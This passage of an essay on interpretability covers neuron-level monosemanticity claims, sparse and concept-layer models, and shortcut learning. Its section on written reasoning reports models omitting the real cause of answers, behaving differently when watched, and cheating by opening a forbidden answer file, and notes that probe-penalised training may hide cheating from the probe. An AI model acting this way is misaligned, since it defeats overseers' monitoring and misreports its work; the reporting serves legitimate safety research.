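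He thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends a meaning step by step. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He also rereads the cat-and-car neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, since it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames as well, and rounded shapes push it the other way. (He makes a similar case for later image networks, where people's ratings of features allow a more direct test.)

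Zvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% isn't comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project had found interpretable in 2023 by its most generous measure. Press coverage often compared the two figures.

| | 2023 project | 2026, GPT-2 XL | 2026, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Unit counted | neurons | neurons | poles |
| Question | Does a written description predict the activations? | Is there one main meaning? | Is there one main job? |

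The middle column is the fairest comparison because it concerns the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata and his AI tools examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the increase. But the tools had improved and the standard had changed, and the two figures alone don't show how much each change contributed.

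Counting poles instead of neurons also changes the result. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those neurons have two different jobs. Cammarata notes that the share also depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

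Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The worry is reasonable, because a clever investigator can find something in common between almost any two things. "Pointed objects" covers cats, cars and pool tables, and would be an easy phrase to think of after seeing the pictures.

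A good description should therefore predict cases that the investigator hasn't seen, and some of Cammarata's seem to. He found a neuron that fired on "pr", on some scrambled-looking web addresses and on Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr". That is unlikely to be a coincidence, but one well-checked neuron doesn't establish a rate of 90%.

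### What the technical paper adds

Goodfire published its promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), on 10 November 2026. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations within the selected experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%, an effect they call modest. In an early scaling law for language models, loss falls roughly as the $-0.05$ power of training compute, so a 2.9% rise is like training with a little over half the compute. That is a real drop in performance, though much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated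 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is rough because the two tests changed different parts of different models.

Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron did in the larger computation and found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

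This largely answers the objection that the descriptions are invented after the fact. But distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In a thousand passages, it would find the one real case and raise about 50 false alarms. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions are also most accurate where the neurons fire most strongly, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

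In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to similar conclusions by examining what a neuron adds to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for two unrelated facts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

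They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

In their other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had done worse than DeepMind's probe. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

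### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Even if 90% is right, a person may still be unable to follow the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post that had received no comments or review, reports a test of 23 open models. The test measured how many of each model's strongest neurons must stay active for every token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

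A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need more than two years of full-time work to read 286,000 of them, and that would cover only a single token. Software can do this instead, and many of those neurons presumably make only a tiny difference to any particular answer. But a list of what each neuron represents still doesn't show how the neurons work together.

inneratom-ai also found that the sparsity of the model Goodfire tested depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is active for every token, untouched. Once that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. This is a criticism of the sparsity figure only, since inneratom-ai had not yet tested whether neurons have one main job.

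Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could also play a part in something dangerous when it fires together with one for socks. His reasoning is sound, because the usual meaning of each neuron doesn't determine the meaning of a combination, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The number of unexplained neurons also grows with the size of the model. If 2–4% of the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, around 27,000 to 53,000 neurons would be unexplained.

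A description of a neuron that holds on the ordinary text used to test it may also fail in unexpected situations. In the terms of the direct-fit theory, the description has its own interpolation zone, the range of inputs similar to those it was tested on. This limit matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate new and harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

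Some praise for Cammarata's essay went much further than this evidence allows. An OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI's staff were not entirely neutral, because the company had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire in the months before late November, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

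Hasson and colleagues expected each unit to help encode many properties, but even on the more cautious conclusion, the evidence from Goodfire and Anthropic suggests that many neurons in large language models have a function that a person can state. Nobody designed those functions, so the models remain good examples of training by fit. If Cammarata is right that neurons have narrower functions in larger models, scale may also produce more of the readable parts it was supposed to make unnecessary.

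### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone can read those steps without a probe. But the steps are part of the model's output, and they may not match what happens inside the model as it reaches its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in which a model's explanation of its method differed from the method it had used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the correct method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

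The steps a model writes before its answer are better evidence of how it reached that answer than an explanation it gives afterwards, because later tokens depend on earlier ones and the model may need the text to solve a hard problem. But these steps can still leave things out. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, the reasoning would have seemed plausible to a reader but omitted the real cause of the answer.

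The value of written reasoning can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning that people and programs reading it have a harder time spotting misbehaviour. OpenAI was assessing its own product and the finding goes against its interest, so there is little reason to doubt it. Booth reports that models can write selectively when they suspect that someone is watching, and can increasingly do the work without writing it down.

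Reading representations avoids some of these problems, because a model may still have to compute a step that it leaves out of its text. Goodfire has tried using representations in training. In one experiment, models had to solve maths puzzles and could open a file containing the answers, but were told not to. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe's signal to penalise cheating, and says this sharply reduced it. So far it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones.

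A readable representation is useful for controlling a model as well as for explaining it. But if training penalises whatever activates a probe, the model may either stop cheating or cheat with a pattern of activity that the probe no longer detects. To find out which has happened, researchers have to check the model's behaviour directly or use a second probe that played no part in the training.

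## Controlled comparisons of accuracy and interpretability

Goodfire used its probe to correct models that nobody had designed to be readable. A developer could instead design a model to be readable from the start. The usual objection is that it would perform worse, as Breiman's decision trees did against his random forests. To measure the difference in performance, researchers need to train both kinds of model on the same data and search thoroughly for the best-performing readable one. They can also check whether opaque models become easier or harder to read as their performance improves.

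### Tables of data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many important decisions, interpretable models can be used with no loss of accuracy. One of her examples, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She reports that three rules, which an algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida, are about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and they predict no arrest for everyone else.

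*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reached a similar result with records of 7,214 defendants from the same county.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Weighted sum of age and number of prior convictions | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine with seven variables | 65.2% |

About 45% of the defendants reoffended within two years, so someone who always predicted "no" would be right 55% of the time. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret, so outperforming it doesn't show much about complex models. The support vector machine is a fairer comparison because it can fit curved boundaries that a weighted sum can't. On these records, the extra flexibility didn't make it more accurate.

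Rudin explains such results by the Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is nearly as low as the best one's. (Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.) If $F$ contains all the models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the set is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

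Breiman's 32 network solutions with about the same error all belonged to one such set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that one model in a thousand belongs to the set, and that 5,000 simple models are scattered among the rest without regard to their accuracy. The chance that at least one simple model belongs to the set is

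$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

Noise in the outcome tends to enlarge the set of models with similar accuracy. For example, luck partly determines who gets arrested, so no model can predict arrests very well, and a great many predict them about equally badly.

The weak point is the assumption about scattering. It is plausible when each column of the table already means something, such as age or blood pressure. It fails for photographs, because one pixel reveals almost nothing about whose face it belongs to, so three rules about pixels will never come close to FaceNet's accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats tables separately from raw data such as images, and makes the stronger claim about tables.

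Later benchmarks mostly support that claim, with some exceptions. Many of them include generalised additive models, which calculate a score of the form

$$\beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_i$ can be any curve, so a patient's predicted risk can rise with age and then level off, and a doctor can see this on a graph. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven such methods with seven other common ones by fitting 68,500 models on 20 datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

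TabArena, a continually updated benchmark that launched in 2025 with 51 datasets, ranks a leading additive method below the best boosted trees and neural networks. But its rating depends on how often a method beats the others, so a method could rate highly even if it won by only a thousandth on nearly every dataset.

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called TabPFN. It takes a whole table of examples as input and predicts the missing answers without further training. On classification tasks it averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for the best boosted-tree method with default settings.

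Those figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers rescaled each dataset so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the unscaled results on a dataset ranged from 0.90 to 0.92, scores of 0.918 and 0.915 would become 0.9 and 0.75. TabPFN's advantage looks real, at least on the small tables it was made for. Whether it justifies giving up a readable model depends on the unscaled difference, which may be tiny for one hospital's records and large for another's.

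### Readable units in image networks

Rudin's group has also tried to build interpretable image classifiers. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs. Adding the matching layer lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. That loss is small, but the gain in interpretability is partial. The user can see that the network matched two beaks, but the earlier layers that made the beaks look similar remain as opaque as before.

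Most research on images has instead tested whether more accurate opaque networks are easier to interpret. A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more units and might not need to use each one for several purposes. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 85%. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between one million and 400 million images.

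The researchers picked 84 units at random from each of nine networks. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. People answered about 80% of these questions correctly, whichever network the unit came from. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

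Even the 80% accuracy overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two new images came from opposite extremes of a unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, so people had understood what activated a unit most without understanding much of its ordinary behaviour. The study also tested only single units, so it could have missed improvements in interpretability if these networks represent features as directions, as the face-recognition network did for sex and viewpoint.

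### Testing the test

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found another problem with that design. A participant can reject an image because it resembles the weakly activating examples, without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if all nine of those examples show corn, the image with corn is probably the wrong answer.

To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32.

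The older study had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, ResNet-50 has an advantage of 23 points over guessing and ViT-B/32 has about 26, which reverses their order. But subtraction isn't the only way to correct for guessing. Suppose that people understand a fraction $k$ of the questions and guess on the rest with success rate $g$. Their total score is $p = k + (1-k)g$, and therefore

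$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment shows that the raw scores aren't comparable, but not that ViT-B/32 is the more readable network.

Colin and colleagues designed a test with no wrong image to reject. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two had learned from images with category labels. The other four were foundation models, meant to serve as a basis for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

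Participants studied examples of a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected to find it. The score for a click depends on the percentile $p$ of the heatmap at that point and the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's average value. For a click above the average, it is

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

A click at the average always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the image. If 70% of the image lies below the average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. Other participants described the features in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with one another. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

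| Model | Learned from | Localisability | Rescored with other heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 |

ViT-B, the supervised model in the same size class as the four foundation models, beat them all. It also did best when the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, although its lead over the nearest foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. People also agreed most in their descriptions of ViT-B's features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest localisability, so people can feel confident about a feature they have misunderstood.

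One explanation is that category labels teach a network to group things the way people do. The method may also slightly favour the supervised models, because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for sorting images into ImageNet's categories.

### What six models can show

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal" to performance, because no correlation between the two was significant. The correlation between localisability and ImageNet accuracy was $-0.48$, but with only six models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about $-0.93$ to $0.54$. The data are compatible with a severe trade-off, no relationship, or capable models being moderately easier to interpret. With so few models, a correlation is significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.81. Every correlation between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation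 was negative, and one reached $-0.77$.

DINOv3, whose objective explicitly encourages features that are active in small regions, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Across the study's six models, this kind of locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability, which is significant even with so few models. But the researchers tested many correlations, and the click test may favour compact features. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among single units and found no reliable one.

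Together, the two studies give good reason not to expect interpretability to improve with accuracy, but they are weak evidence about whether it has to fall as accuracy rises. Testing that would require training one design many times on the same images and varying only how strongly the training favors interpretable features.

### Language models with most weights removed

OpenAI has run an experiment much closer to this with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

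They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit that performs a task. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when everything else was frozen at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

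The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

In another model, the researchers found a circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the same number of brackets gives a weaker signal in longer text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but 0.02 among a hundred. The researchers predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists if the lists were long enough, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding the circuit revealed a weakness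 that a test with only short lists would have missed.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. By the rough scaling law used earlier for Goodfire's neuron test, a sparse model trained with the same computing power as a dense one would have a loss about 26% to 41% higher.

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improves this trade-off, so a bigger sparse model can be both more capable and more readable than a smaller one. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think this kind of sparse model is unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from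 a year later, still lists the size limit and the amount of computation required as unsolved problems.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train special models as a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with adjustable links that translate between their activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. If this works on harder tasks, a developer could keep the efficient dense model and use the sparse one to explain it.

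### Small circuits and single weights

A small circuit doesn't necessarily show how the model works. The search looks for any small set of parts that can do the task, and it might find one that works differently from the intact network. Gao and colleagues guarded against this by deleting the circuit's parts from the full model, which badly damaged its performance. A report from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but also presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the model computes. Deleting the parts shows that the model needs them for the task, but not that it uses them in the way the circuit diagram suggests.

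In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time instead of choosing tasks. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, affected predictions around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

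They then tested the rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied. Let $C_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $C_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $C_f$ the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ holds. The rule's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{C_f - C_0}{C_\varnothing - C_0}$$

If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and switching it back on only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% and apply to no more than half the text, and the opposite rule could recover at most 25%.

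| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold, from 1.5% to 9.6%, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does. The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia shows how easily a description can fit the examples it was based on.

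These models are still tiny. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model of this general kind as a testbed for interpretability methods. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and its small capacity limits how abstract its features can be.

### An eight-billion-parameter model with a concept layer

A company called Guide Labs has taken a cheaper approach and made only the last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The main network is a transformer. Before its activity can affect the choice of a token, it passes through a layer that splits it into three parts:

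$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ combines concepts from a library of over 33,000 that the company labelled in the training data, $\hat u$ combines concepts that the model found without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score of a possible token $y$ is $\bar h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. It therefore splits exactly into

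$$\hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token. A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered that token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with scale, rather than a growing penalty. In their fits, loss falls as the $-0.060$ power of compute for ordinary models that predict one token at a time, and as the $-0.070$ power for models with the concept layer. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, this difference would lower the interpretable model's loss by about 7% relative to the ordinary model's.

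The gap between the interpretable and ordinary models appears to shrink as the models grow, but the researchers acknowledge that the smallest models probably make this improvement look too steep. At ten million parameters, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the model and handicaps it badly, whereas at eight billion it makes up 4%. If the fitted trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones, but this is hard to believe and the error margins are very wide.

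At full size, they compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers.

| Model | Base version, average | Version trained to follow instructions, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of its rivals (including Gemma 7B, which has no instruction-trained score), and the instruction-trained version scores about 26% below, but the two averages come from different sets of tests. The rivals used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so interpretability can't account for the whole gap. It can't be ruled out as a cause either, since the models also differ in their data and design. Most of the rivals date from 2023 and 2024, so "competitive" here means competitive with fairly old, small models.

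After Steerling-8B's second stage of training, its concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to each token's score. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, which nobody had named in advance, so it may overstate how much of the model a person can read. The layer also shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the transformer determined that those concepts were relevant. If the model wrongly treats a patient's message as a joke, the user may see that a "humour" concept contributed but not what triggered it.

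Other researchers disagree about how much interpretable design reduces performance. The January survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and report interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. Both could be right, because an interpretable design that performs as well as an opaque one may exist even for tasks where the designs tried so far do much worse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing attempts into five design principles, so sparse weights and concept layers are far from the only options.

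### How the cost depends on the data

The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is strongest for tables with meaningful columns and noisy outcomes, such as criminal records. In deciding what to record, people have already identified many of the useful features, and a short formula can use them. On cleaner or more complicated tables, the best opaque methods are sometimes more accurate, usually by margins that someone could weigh against the value of a readable model.

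With images and text, the network has to construct the useful variables itself. The bird classifier lost a few points of accuracy, and OpenAI's sparse transformers needed an enormous amount of extra computing power to produce circuits that people could trace connection by connection. Steerling-8B seems to have sacrificed much less, but people can also read much less of its computation. The trade-off therefore depends on how much of the computation someone wants to read, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

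No one has published a comparison of systems like GPT-6 Astra with an interpretable model of similar scale, so nobody knows whether an interpretable design would have reduced their performance. A direct test would require training a large model twice on the same data, once with a concept layer and once without, roughly doubling an already high training cost.

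## Cases where a good score hides the wrong mechanism

People usually compare opaque and readable models by their scores. The main reply to Hasson and colleagues' side of the argument is that a score measures how often a model's answers are right, but very different procedures can give the same answers.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape always gives the right answer. The background usually does too, because 98% of the cows stand on grass and 98% of the camels on sand. On a test of 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal, a network that uses only the background gets 980 right. A second network uses only shape but misreads 2% of the photographs because they are blurred, so it also gets about 980 right. If people score 98% too, both networks have reached human level.

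The two networks differ on the 20 photographs that show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The background network gets all 20 wrong, and the shape network gets nearly all of them right. An investigator who looked at those 20 separately would see the difference, but she would first have to think of checking the backgrounds. In a zoo, where the background has nothing to do with the animal, the shape network still scores 98% and the background network scores 50%.

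Training does little to prevent this. Once a network has learned to use the background, only the 2% of training photographs where the background is misleading still push it to learn anything else. An over-parameterised network can memorise those exceptions, and then it scores 100% on the training photographs, 98% on the test and 50% in the zoo. Ten times as many photographs from the same places wouldn't help much, because the background would still match the animal in 98% of them.

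### Shortcuts in trained networks

A cue like the grass is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing.

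At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in the data favours shape: the network could go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, could not have used position in this way. Someone who knew only the architecture and the training data might therefore have foreseen the failure, which counts in favour of the kind of understanding Hasson and colleagues recommend.

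Networks can also learn shortcuts from real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and classified a cat as an elephant when its image was given the texture of elephant skin. They also argue that a larger dataset doesn't by itself remove shortcuts, because large and varied datasets have systematic biases too.

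Their medical example is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital let the network predict pneumonia fairly well without learning much about the disease.

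A made-up case shows how far that can go. Two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 30% of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia but only 2% at hospital B. A network that knows only the hospital gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. A randomly chosen sick patient comes from A with probability $30/32 \approx 0.94$, and a healthy one comes from B with probability $98/168 \approx 0.58$. If ties count as half, the chance that the network scores the sick patient higher is

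$$0.94 \times 0.58 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.94 \times 0.42 + 0.06 \times 0.58) \approx 0.76$$

The score is 0.5 at each hospital alone, so no doctor would learn anything from the tool, even though the score across both hospitals makes it look mediocre but useful.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues tell an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. Hasson and colleagues want their field to rely less on controlled experiments of this kind, but more observations of rats in the same maze would not have revealed the mistake.

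### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that shortcuts are often unpredictable, because training the same network on the same data can produce different faults. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training.

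They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
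|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. On ordinary images they would be about half a point apart, and that difference would not predict which copy does better on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that have the same test score but behave differently outside the test. The procedure picks one of these models more or less at random. Breiman's 32 networks are an early example.

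Underspecification differs from the pneumonia network's problem. That network's shortcut improved its score, so a developer who selected for the score would tend to get the shortcut. Among the fifty networks, handling pixelated images badly didn't improve the score. This makes underspecification easier to fix in one respect, because a developer can choose the copy that handles such images better without giving up accuracy, provided she has a test that identifies it.

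The same thing happened with medical systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The networks performed alike on the four camera types used in training but varied more on a fifth type. Two of them gave equally well-calibrated probabilities for the first four types but clearly different ones for the fifth. Only 287 photographs came from the fifth type, but the researchers judged the extra variation too large to be chance ($p = 0.007$).

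Opacity is not the only cause, since very simple models can have the same problem. In another of their studies, the models were weighted sums of genetic variants that predicted pressure inside the eye. A thousand of these sums did about equally well on British people, but their British scores were almost unrelated to their scores on a non-British group, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

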